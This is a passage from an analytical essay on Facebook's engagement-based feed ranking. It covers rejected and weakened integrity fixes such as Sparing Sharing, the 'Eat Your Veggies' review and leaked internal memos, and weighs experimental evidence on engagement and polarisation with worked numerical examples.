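Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared posts energetically to sell cookies. He later said he didn't remember this example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

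Kaplan had a point, since sharing a lot is not misconduct. But cutting the penalty so much may leave very little of its effect. If the full penalty had lowered a user's chance of seeing a post by 20%, the approved version, at a fifth of the strength, would have lowered it by 4%. Going by Narayanan's simulation, the full penalty would have shrunk the post's reach tenfold, while the approved version would barely have changed it. Sparing Sharing may not have lasted even in its weaker form. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Gizmodo's directory of the published documents, lists an internal note titled "Depreciating Sparing Sharing", which suggests that staff at least considered ending it.

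Other proposals had uneven political effects even when they did not mention politics. Staff found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so a measure against clickbait headlines affected conservative material more. Facebook's internal review process stopped an effort to suppress political clickbait more strongly than other clickbait. The policy team's objections ended work on a classifier for "hyperpolarized" content. Uribe, who left within the year, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that executives were too focused on American politics, and that in other countries proposals like his did not mainly affect conservatives.

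Common Ground, a Facebook task force on polarisation, suggested moving heated arguments into temporary subgroups and recommending a wider range of groups to users. It warned in 2018 that its work might lower engagement, and described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth". Horwitz and Seetharaman do not say whether that warning determined what Facebook did with the proposals.

Facebook's vice president for integrity replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He did not deny any of the individual decisions, but wrote that the newspaper had used "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" and ignored dozens of other changes. He said some of the steps Facebook had taken came at the expense of revenue. He also defended the review process as an answer to critics who said technology companies did too little to anticipate misuse of their products.

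Later that year, Roose and colleagues reported on "correct the record", a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19. Two people familiar with the decision said policy executives vetoed expanding it because the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Rosen responded that the tool had been less effective than hoped.

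The other case was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that attract a flood of hateful comments without clearly breaking the rules themselves. Facebook limited it to groups because, according to two people, the policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen objected that the classifier might punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents bury a page by filling it with abuse. That is a weakness in the design, whatever else influenced the decision. Rosen denied that the company had shelved either project because of political concerns or lower use of Facebook.

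Haugen's documents add support to the political explanation. Cameron and colleagues describe a post from August 2019 in which an employee wrote that Facebook had dropped an update favouring "high quality" news because it wanted to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias. A year later, staff complained that Facebook was still adding posts from highly partisan pages to people's feeds. The public relations department and the feed's policy team appear to have blocked a fix for the same reason.

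A Facebook spokesperson had told Gizmodo that the company did not build changes to the feed and then withhold them because of their effect on one party. The company declined to comment on the contradiction. These are employees' accounts of decisions, and a former integrity worker warns in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that outsiders easily misread such posts because they don't know the company's posting culture. But the internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy*, which Tom Cunningham also wrote in December 2020, quotes a written objection from July 2020, when someone vetoed changes to group recommendations because they might lead to "accusations of shadow-banning and/or FB bias" during the election.

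In a 2016 presentation about Germany, a Facebook researcher had already written that the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. In August 2020, a month after the veto, data scientists told executives that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the largest civic groups. The Wall Street Journal reports that Facebook stepped up an overhaul of groups only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The stated reason for the veto was fear of politicians, not of a drop in comments or visits. It may still have been a commercial decision, because a government that thinks Facebook is biased can damage its business.

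### Fixes that Facebook adopted

Rosen's list of adopted measures includes reducing clickbait headlines, ranking comments better and limiting which groups Facebook recommends. Facebook also demotes pages and groups that repeatedly share false stories. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions* found that engagement per post dropped significantly after a website or group had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false.

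Facebook applied this penalty unevenly. Cunningham's memo says that in early 2020 the public policy team challenged the "repeat offender" status of several publishers, mostly large conservative ones. More recently, Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading in the United States* reported that the company had turned off its system for limiting the spread of misinformation in the US.

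Facebook adopted another fix temporarily. It gives news publishers a secret score for the quality of their journalism, which normally has little effect on ranking. After the November 2020 election, staff showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral, and he agreed to give the score more weight. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, although its effect on the time users spent on Facebook was unclear. Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent, and John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said the company would study the results.

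The largest lasting change came in 2021. In August Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. In an internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company was blunter, writing "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" because of such predictions. This went further than the removal of downstream MSI in 2020. In the earlier example of Ana and the accusation against a politician, the 2020 change removed the points for what her friends and their friends might do, and the 2021 change also removed the points for how likely Ana herself was to comment or share.

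Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Facebook had tested an alternative for 15 days in 2020. It ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The change affected only a small part of the feed, since political content made up about 6% of what the average American user saw, according to a November 2020 company statement cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

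The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that Facebook had gone further in late 2021, when Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Demoting whole topics was a poor substitute for acting against false or hostile posts. Views of news from publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of news from less trusted outlets. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users disliked the result.

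Meta retreated from the most aggressive version of its reduction in political content. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Times (2023) that people had wanted to see less politics but still be able to engage with it, and that the company had done that. In an April 2023 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Meta said it was still giving less weight to engagement when ranking political posts and more to what users say in surveys.

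## Did the fixes really cost engagement, and did the ranking really do harm?

Critics of Facebook's decisions assume that protecting users reduced engagement and that the ranking the company kept did harm. Managers mostly judged the loss of engagement from short tests, while employees inferred the harm from surveys, the spread of false posts, and what publishers and political parties told them. Longer experiments and outside research weaken both assumptions.

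### What protection costs after a month and after two years

One Facebook experiment directly measured how integrity work affected engagement. For a random group of users, the company removed some of the terms in the ranking formula that lower the score of poor-quality posts. Staff called this group the "minimal integrity holdout". Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month its members were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. Removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) made the biggest difference. After two years, however, the holdout group was less active than users who had kept the protections.

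The one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal document. The two-year result comes from *Broken Code*, a 2023 book by the reporter Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large that result was.

YouTube got a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. These figures come from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book, and companies have little reason to publicise demotions that caused a lasting drop in engagement.

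*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought such reversals were rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. The participants also suspected that published work overstates how common reversals are because they make interesting stories. But they named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more likely, and much integrity work consists of such changes. For example, when Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, they put more effort into refining their searches, which can look like engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

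The evidence on both sides is thin. Sigerson and colleagues cite the same Facebook and YouTube tests as the earlier workshop paper, so their paper does not independently confirm the results. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when they are going badly, so few changes that initially reduce engagement are tested long enough to show a recovery.

A simple calculation shows how a short test can mislead. Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. Suppose a demotion costs 0.5% of use at once, but eventually adds 1% because more people keep coming back. If that gain builds up with a half-life of 30 days, the net effect in per cent after t days is

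−0.5 + (1 − 2^(−t/30))

With these invented numbers, the company sees a loss of 0.35% after one week and 0.22% after two weeks. It breaks even after a month and is 0.38% ahead after three months. A team that decides after two weeks would reject a change that makes the product more popular.

If protection works like this, Facebook failed partly because it judged fixes over too short a period. A company that rejects such a fix is making a commercial mistake, which it could correct by running longer tests, without having to value safety above growth.

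That probably explains only some of the refusals. The holdout's largest effects came from clickbait and ad farms, which disappoint the people who click on them. Nobody has published a two-year result for removing the downstream boost from all posts, or for the stronger demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world". People may tire of misleading headlines and still return every day for a political argument. Zuckerberg could hardly have known the two-year result when he declined to extend the downstream fix in April 2020, since the write-up of the holdout's first month dates only from 2019.

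### The price of giving up engagement ranking

Usage falls much more when companies stop ranking by predicted engagement altogether. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent fell 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Facebook users who were switched to such a feed in 2020 spent 20% less time on the platform over the next three months, and their Instagram counterparts spent 10% less.

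These losses are a poor guide to how much engagement integrity work loses, because a chronological feed also removes many of the ranking terms that demote bad posts. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, users with the chronological feed used Facebook less, and the share of their views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 70% higher than with the ranked feed.

A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which is much closer to what some Facebook employees had wanted. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly US user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced time spent by about 5%. The 2019 proposal would have slowed only deep reshares, so the reduction would presumably have been smaller.

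### What the 2020 experiments found about attitudes

Meta and outside academics collaborated on both 2020 experiments, which *Science* published in July 2023. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed on a random group of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. On Facebook, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language. They also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their views on issues, political knowledge and hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation) did not change significantly.

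Removing reshares had a similarly large effect on what users saw, with less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. There was no detectable change in their polarisation, trust in the media or support for political violence. A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

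Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and similarly found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new MSI ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. That undermines Zuckerberg's public reason for the change, but it is also evidence against the idea that MSI made the average user noticeably unhappier.

Together, these results make it unlikely that Facebook's ranking was changing the average American user's attitudes much from month to month. They are less informative about the years before. The participants had long used ranked feeds, had already chosen whom to follow, and had friends whose feeds Facebook was still ranking. The participants were also unusually heavy users, and only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare study took part. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the project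 as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### The dispute over emergency changes

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiments were running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues used the ordinary ranked feed as their comparison, but their paper did not report that the feed's ranking had changed partway through.

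Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one may therefore have been temporary. *Science* conceded in an editorial published alongside their criticism that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

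The correction can be roughly estimated. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so for every 100 such views in the chronological feed there were about 59 in the ranked one. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed's untrustworthy share would then still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by about 22% instead of 41%. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the experiment began weeks before the election, so this is only an indication. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation might mean the true effect of the changes was larger than 24%.

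The criticism applies less directly to the null results for attitudes. A calmer feed than usual would have narrowed the contrast between the groups and could have hidden an effect, but Bagchi and colleagues say only that other results may have been affected. Their finding also supports part of the case against Facebook, because it suggests that the company could substantially cut exposure to untrustworthy news when it wanted to. *Science*'s readers could not have seen this from the original paper. Later in the dispute, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected more broadly that academics in such collaborations depend on the platform's own data and classifiers.

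### Newer field experiments

Researchers have since run experiments without a platform's help, and some of these have detected effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes.

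Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switch the ranking off still see the accounts they already follow. This could also explain the null result in Facebook's 2020 experiment, which switched the ranking off. However, the asymmetry may instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently from those who don't. The effects also depend on what X's ranking favoured in 2023, and even on X, affective polarisation did not change in either direction.

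Other researchers changed the ranking itself. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's X feeds. This changed people's warmth towards each party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

The largest of these studies ran for six months around the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party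 and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. For comparison, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US over recent decades. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly.

Stray and colleagues also found that the changes reduced daily active time by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Their subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is fair for X but generous for Facebook, where most of the changes lowered use. The losses were small, though, and the study covered only desktop computers. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the two changes that brought in news or political posts challenging party stereotypes.

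These experiments show that ranking can affect political attitudes, at least a little, but none of them tested Facebook's 2018 ranking.

### Why experiments on individual users miss publishers

Narayanan's warning about harms that A/B tests cannot detect applies to all of these experiments. Publishers and parties were still posting for everyone outside the test groups, so the experiments could not measure how they would change their posts if the ranking changed for all users. One of the main accusations against MSI is that it rewarded them for angrier posts.

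The problem can be written down simply. Let Y be some outcome for a user, such as hostility to the other party. It depends on the ranking the user has and on the pool of posts, P, that the ranking draws on. The pool depends in turn on the ranking most people have, because that determines which posts pay off. An experiment on a small group measures

Y(new ranking, P under old ranking) − Y(old ranking, P under old ranking)

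whereas the effect of changing the ranking for everyone is

Y(new ranking, P under new ranking) − Y(old ranking, P under old ranking)

The experiment holds the pool fixed, so it leaves out the effects of changes in the pool. Suppose a party's attacks on its rivals reach a million users, and an experiment halves their reach among 10,000 of them. The party loses 5,000 views, or 0.5%, and has no reason to change its tone. If Facebook halved their reach among all the users, the party would lose half a million views and would probably notice.

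The same limitation applies to estimates of the fixes' effect on engagement. Even users in the minimal integrity holdout saw posts from publishers who knew that Facebook was demoting clickbait for nearly everyone. If Facebook had removed those protections for all users, publishers would have had a reason to make more clickbait, and use might have fallen sooner or further than the holdout suggests.

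Researchers studying the pool of posts mostly have to compare periods before and after a change, which makes it hard to separate the change's effects from those of everything else that happened at the time. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democratic parties posted more often. The paper concludes only that it "seems possible" that Facebook's changes were responsible, and the year between the MSI announcement and the doubling is a reason for caution.

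The time-series estimates from Zaman and colleagues, who found a more political mix of posts after the 2018 update, have a similar weakness. After Facebook's 2016 change in favour of friends and family, they found no significant change in the political share of posts for two years, then a rise of as much as 9.1% after four. But the last two of those years came after the 2018 update, so the method may have attributed effects of that update to the 2016 change. When Facebook reduced the reach of political content in 2021, the number of political posts fell by only about half a per cent and their share did not change. A larger fall would be expected if publishers responded strongly to what the ranking rewarded, although pages that exist to discuss politics may have had nothing else to post.

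There is stronger evidence that engagement ranking favours divisive posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* surveyed Twitter users about how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. A reaction to one tweet may not last, but the extra reach still gives publishers a reason to write more posts like it. Statements by political parties and by BuzzFeed's chief executive fit this account. No one has measured how much this changed politics.

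### How far to trust the leaked documents

Facebook's complaint that the documents were a curated selection is strongest on the question of harm. Haugen was looking for evidence of harm, so a memo about a harmless ranking change was presumably less likely to become public. But the collection also includes results that don't suit her case, such as the survey that found no effect on well-being, which makes it less plausible that she deliberately chose one-sided evidence.

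Some files also record work in progress. Anyone who read only the 2019 write-up of the minimal integrity holdout, titled "First look", would conclude that integrity work reduces engagement, but the two-year result reversed that conclusion. Other memos describe experiments whose later results never leaked, and there is no way to know how many of those findings also changed.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what its author was in a position to know. A data scientist can report a test's results first-hand but may have only a colleague's word for why an executive rejected a proposal. Stepanov's note about downstream MSI is unusually good evidence of an executive's reasons because she had briefed Zuckerberg herself.

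The documents are therefore most reliable on how the ranking worked, what tests found at the time and which metrics managers asked about. Facebook's 2021 decision to stop using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts supports employees' criticism of that ranking. The documents are much weaker on whether the ranking made whole societies more hostile, since employees could not measure that either. They also support the claim that managers expected some fixes to reduce engagement and counted that against the fixes. Longer-term evidence suggests the managers were wrong about clickbait, but nobody has published a test long enough to tell whether they were wrong about political posts.

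## How did the company's way of deciding favour engagement?

When Zuckerberg declined to remove the downstream boost from all posts, he was weighing a likely loss of MSI against a benefit that was hard to measure. Many of Facebook's decisions involved a similar trade-off, and its procedures drew attention to the loss while making it easy to doubt the benefit. Documents and former employees describe six features of those procedures that favoured engagement, most of which would have done so even if nobody involved had preferred profit to safety.

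### Use was easier to measure than harm

Facebook could see within days whether a change made people like, comment or share less. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes the routine, drawing on the account of Krishna Gade, who managed the feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018. A team trained a new model, ran an A/B test, and discarded the model if engagement fell too much. After a launch, engineers received alerts when likes or comments were down and looked for the cause.

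Measures of harm were much rougher. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal estimate that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform. The data scientist who made the estimate thought it was optimistic, because earlier and more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%. According to a second memo, Facebook had no model that caught "even a majority of integrity harms". When BuzzFeed News reported the 5% estimate in December 2020, Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, objected that it wrongly compared views with pieces of content. The data scientist had already considered that objection and said it did not change the conclusion.

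Rosen wrote in May 2020 that Facebook's systems detected almost 90% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. Public figures such as this one didn't measure how much of all the hate speech on Facebook was removed. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removes 50, 45 of which its software found before a user complained. Facebook can then truthfully report 90%, although 95% of the hateful comments are still up.

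Averages can also hide harm that falls on a few people. Haugen told a UK parliamentary committee that Facebook could sort users into communities by the pages and groups they interacted with, and that about 4% of these communities received 80% of the misinformation (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). An experiment that compares averages could easily miss a change that made things much worse for that 4%.

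Staff who had talked to victims found that the victims' accounts were not enough. A former safety researcher, quoted in pinoydb's *Facebook Failed the People Who Tried to Improve It* (2022), described telling product meetings about a woman who got 40 direct messages from strangers in one day. The researcher had to back up such stories with quantitative data.

Hao reports that Facebook based pay incentives on engagement and growth metrics, and performance reviews on whether employees completed projects, so they learned to drop projects that met resistance. One former researcher said his team had proposed showing less depressing material to users who seemed drawn to it, which meant no longer ranking their feeds for engagement alone. Leaders hesitated over this, but strongly backed a project to detect people at risk of suicide during live broadcasts, which needed no change to ranking and barely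 affected engagement. The researcher called that project "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disputed this and said the project had led to more wellness checks. A spokesperson could find no record of the proposal to change ranking.

### Fixes had to prove more than growth changes

Facebook applied the engagement test to models that caught rule-breaking posts as well as to models that ranked the feed. An integrity team could therefore fail the test even when it succeeded at its job, which could not happen to a team whose job was to increase use.

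Facebook had no equally strict test for harm. According to Hao, it had a tool for checking whether a model treated groups of users fairly, but did not require the feed or advertising teams to use it. Haugen told the Senate that the staff responsible for growth worked separately from those who studied harm, and that new growth projects regularly undid fixes that integrity teams had fought for (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use*, 2021). She told the British committee that managers saw safety as a "cost centre" and would not accept sessions that were even 1% shorter.

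Facebook probably scrutinised growth changes too, but less strictly than fixes. Haugen also said that the company weighed harm against growth in its experiments, and no published document exempts growth changes from having to be shown to be safe. But Stepanov's note about downstream MSI records an explicit condition for a fix, that it must not materially reduce MSI, and no comparable condition for a growth change has come to light.

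### How a launch rule can reject a good fix

Suppose a company uses a common unit, the point, to compare lost use with avoided harm. It tests a fix that slightly reduces use and seems to prevent a larger amount of harm. The company can estimate the lost use precisely because use is easy to measure, but its estimate of the avoided harm is imprecise because harm is rare and hard to detect.

| Effect of the fix | Estimate, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
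|---|---|---|---|
| Use | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Harm avoided | +0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Net | +0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 |

The company's launch criterion blocks any change that causes a statistically significant loss of use, unless the change also brings a significant benefit. The loss is significant because its interval excludes zero. The benefit is not significant, since its interval includes zero, so the company rejects the fix. Yet the best estimate of the benefit is a gain of 0.4 points. If the company knows nothing else about the fix, there is about an 84% chance that it does more good than harm.

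Suppose 20 teams each propose a fix with these results. The company rejects all 20, which keeps 4 points of use but gives up a 12-point reduction in harm. If the errors are independent and the effects add up, the 95% interval for the total net benefit runs from about 4.5 to 11.5 points. The company can be confident that the fixes are worth having as a group, though not that any particular one is.

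Under the same rule, the company approves 20 growth changes with the opposite effects. Each adds 0.2 points of use and causes 0.6 points of harm that the test cannot confirm. Together they produce another net loss of 8 points, but the company records them as 20 statistically solid successes.

Early estimates of a fix's benefit are often too high, because teams put forward the ideas that did best in tests. If the true benefit were half the estimate, each fix would still be worth 0.1 points. Setting a common unit is harder, because someone has to decide how many lost visits preventing one threat is worth. A company that never decides this openly still decides it through its launch rule, which here counts any harm the company can't confirm as zero.

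Facebook is not known to have had a formal rule like this one. Gade's account and Stepanov's note suggest a looser version, in which managers judged whether the loss was too large. The minimal integrity holdout avoided part of the problem by testing many protections together, but it measured their effect on use, not how much harm they prevented.

### Disputes went to one executive

When departments could not agree on a fix, they took the dispute to Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that staff would "frame up the different points of view" for him. He settled the dispute over Sparing Sharing in a short meeting of this kind and asked staff not to bring him something like that again, which gave them a reason to accept weaker fixes before a dispute reached him. The short meetings also favoured engagement because a chief executive can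 grasp a forecast drop in MSI in a few minutes far more easily than a disagreement about how to measure polarisation.

Zuckerberg could also redirect a whole team quickly. In April 2018 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, set up a group to study the social effects of Facebook's algorithms. Hao reports that it received few resources until September, when Zuckerberg first met him to discuss its work. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. By the end of the meeting, the group's top priority was algorithmic bias, and it then got more money and staff. Facebook denied choosing this subject to protect growth or prepare for regulation.

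Facebook's feed integrity team had been working since 2017 on changes to the recommendation systems to limit misinformation, so Hao goes too far in concluding that no team had a mandate to make such changes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, also said Hao's article mischaracterised how the company ranked content, according to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*.

Haugen told senators that Zuckerberg had built an organisation in which "the metrics make the decision", and that this was itself a decision for which he was responsible. Zuckerberg controlled more than 55% of the voting shares, so the other shareholders could not overrule him. Good Morning America reported Facebook's reply that Haugen had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. That is a reason to rely more on Shepard and Stepanov for how such meetings went, but it does not affect the evidence about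 who controlled the votes.

### The "Eat Your Veggies" review

Every significant new integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". People familiar with it told Horwitz and Seetharaman that disapproval from Joel Kaplan's policy team or the communications department alone could end a project.

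The review's defenders had a serious argument, because a few engineers who could change what two billion people read should have to justify those changes to someone. Shepard, who helped set up the review, said engineers used to autonomy "maybe over-rotated a bit" after the 2016 election, and that people reasonably worried that the engineers' politics might influence the platform. Kaplan said he wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to changes that could have unintended effects. Rosen described the review as a general process for vetting new products.

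The policy department, which checked proposed changes, also managed Facebook's relations with governments, so it had its own reasons to avoid changes that would anger politicians. Giving several departments a veto also protected the existing ranking, which was based on engagement. If five departments each independently approved 80% of proposals, only about a third would get past all five.

Hao's account of a detector for medical misinformation shows how a reasonable-sounding standard, that a tool should affect conservatives and liberals equally, could block a fix. The detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. According to a former researcher, members of Kaplan's team stopped it because it affected conservatives more than liberals. Facebook's own guidance, which Quiñonero's group wrote later, took the opposite view, that if one side posts more misinformation, a fair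 model will flag more of that side's posts.

Suppose conservative users post 300 false medical claims and liberal users post 100. A detector that catches 80% of each group's false claims flags 240 and 80. If the company requires equal numbers from each group, it has to let 160 of the flagged conservative claims through, and it stops 160 false claims instead of 320. If liberal users had posted more of the false claims, the same requirement would have protected liberal users.

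The story of the detector has only one source, an unnamed researcher. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases. But a data scientist who left in December 2020 after more than five years at Facebook made a similar complaint. In a farewell note obtained by BuzzFeed News, the data scientist said Facebook had diluted or killed "a dozen proposals" to measure the quality of posts because the proposals affected one side of American politics more.

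### Weaker fixes instead of refusals

Horwitz and Seetharaman say that other projects, like Sparing Sharing, were "weakened, not killed". The partial victories they list include penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news and efforts to promote stories that appealed to a broad range of users. The Wall Street Journal later corrected its podcast *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), which had wrongly suggested that executives took no steps against polarisation.

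The ten proposals compared earlier only partly support the idea that Facebook weakened proposals more often than it refused them. It adopted two, weakened or limited four, and rejected or set aside four. But two of the rejected proposals, removing downstream MSI and notifying people about false news, would have extended fixes that Facebook already used more narrowly. The ten are also the cases that reporters and leakers noticed, and flat refusals are more newsworthy than weakened proposals, so refusals may be overrepresented.

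A compromise that weakens a fix to protect engagement can also make the fix harder to justify later. If the company in the invented example cut its fix to a fifth of its strength, the expected benefit would fall from 0.6 points to 0.12, but the measurement uncertainty would stay the same. The company would then need about 25 times as many users in the test to detect the benefit as reliably. A manager reviewing the fix a year later would find little evidence that it worked and might reasonably propose ending it.

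Weak fixes also let a company tell its critics truthfully that it has acted. No one has shown that Rosen's 2020 list of measures against polarisation was inaccurate, but readers cannot tell from such a list how strong each measure was.

### Sponsors and staff left

In 2017 and 2018, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed a task force on polarisation called Common Ground. Its data scientists found that some groups, often built around hobbies, brought people of different backgrounds together, while others seemed to encourage members to fight or to demonise outsiders. The team wanted to reduce the vilification of opponents without policing opinions or trying to change beliefs, and warned that some of its ideas would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". People who heard Kaplan said he called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic".

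Support for this work faded after March 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. Eli Pariser, who had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials, said the company moved from soul-searching to a belief that the media would hate it whatever it did. That September, managers told staff working on the feed that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress those posts unless they broke a specific rule.

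Cox left several months later. The immediate cause was a disagreement over encrypted messaging, so his departure doesn't show that Facebook pushed him out over integrity work. He had already lost most of his fights over integrity work, but his departure left the remaining staff without a senior advocate. Common Ground disbanded. The integrity teams survived, though many of their senior members left the company or moved to Instagram.

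After the 2020 election, Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team and moved the staff into other parts of the company. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told BuzzFeed News that this would integrate the work better. Former employees said managers had grown tired of the team's criticism, according to a news report quoted by Nieman Lab. Haugen said the decision convinced her that the problems needed outside help. She also said that most of her next group of seven had come from Civic Integrity. Within six months they had moved to other jobs or left Facebook.

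Farewell notes overrepresent unhappy people, and some people who wrote them also reported progress. One departing data scientist wrote that Facebook had made dozens of interventions around the 2020 election and that reports of violence and incitement were lower than expected. But the departures did harm that no A/B test would measure, because a proposal that takes several years to argue for depends on people who remember the earlier tests and can explain why the last version failed.

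### Rival logics or simply profit?

Hao attributed everything Facebook does to Zuckerberg's "relentless desire for growth", and Haugen's main accusation was much the same. According to Whistleblower Network News, Zuckerberg replied that it was "deeply illogical" to argue that Facebook deliberately pushed content that made people angry for profit. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company's leaders. Both denials concern intentions, and Haugen partly agreed, telling senators that she did not think Facebook had ever set out to make a destructive platform.

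Some sociologists instead describe Meta as divided between three logics, or ways of justifying what it does. Under the logic of engagement, users are an audience for advertisers, and the company relies on figures such as daily users and MSI. Under the logic of public debate, they are citizens who need accurate information, and under the logic of well-being, they are people whose health the company should protect. Each logic has its own teams and measures. In this analysis, engagement usually takes priority. The other two help the company keep its reputation, though the staff hired to pursue them may sometimes change what it does.

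The evidence for the three logics comes mostly from Meta's public statements, which show how Meta justifies its decisions better than how it makes them. The analysis bases its claim that engagement usually takes priority on a few leaked cases, and it simplifies one of them. It says executives shelved the demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world", but Facebook approved a milder version.

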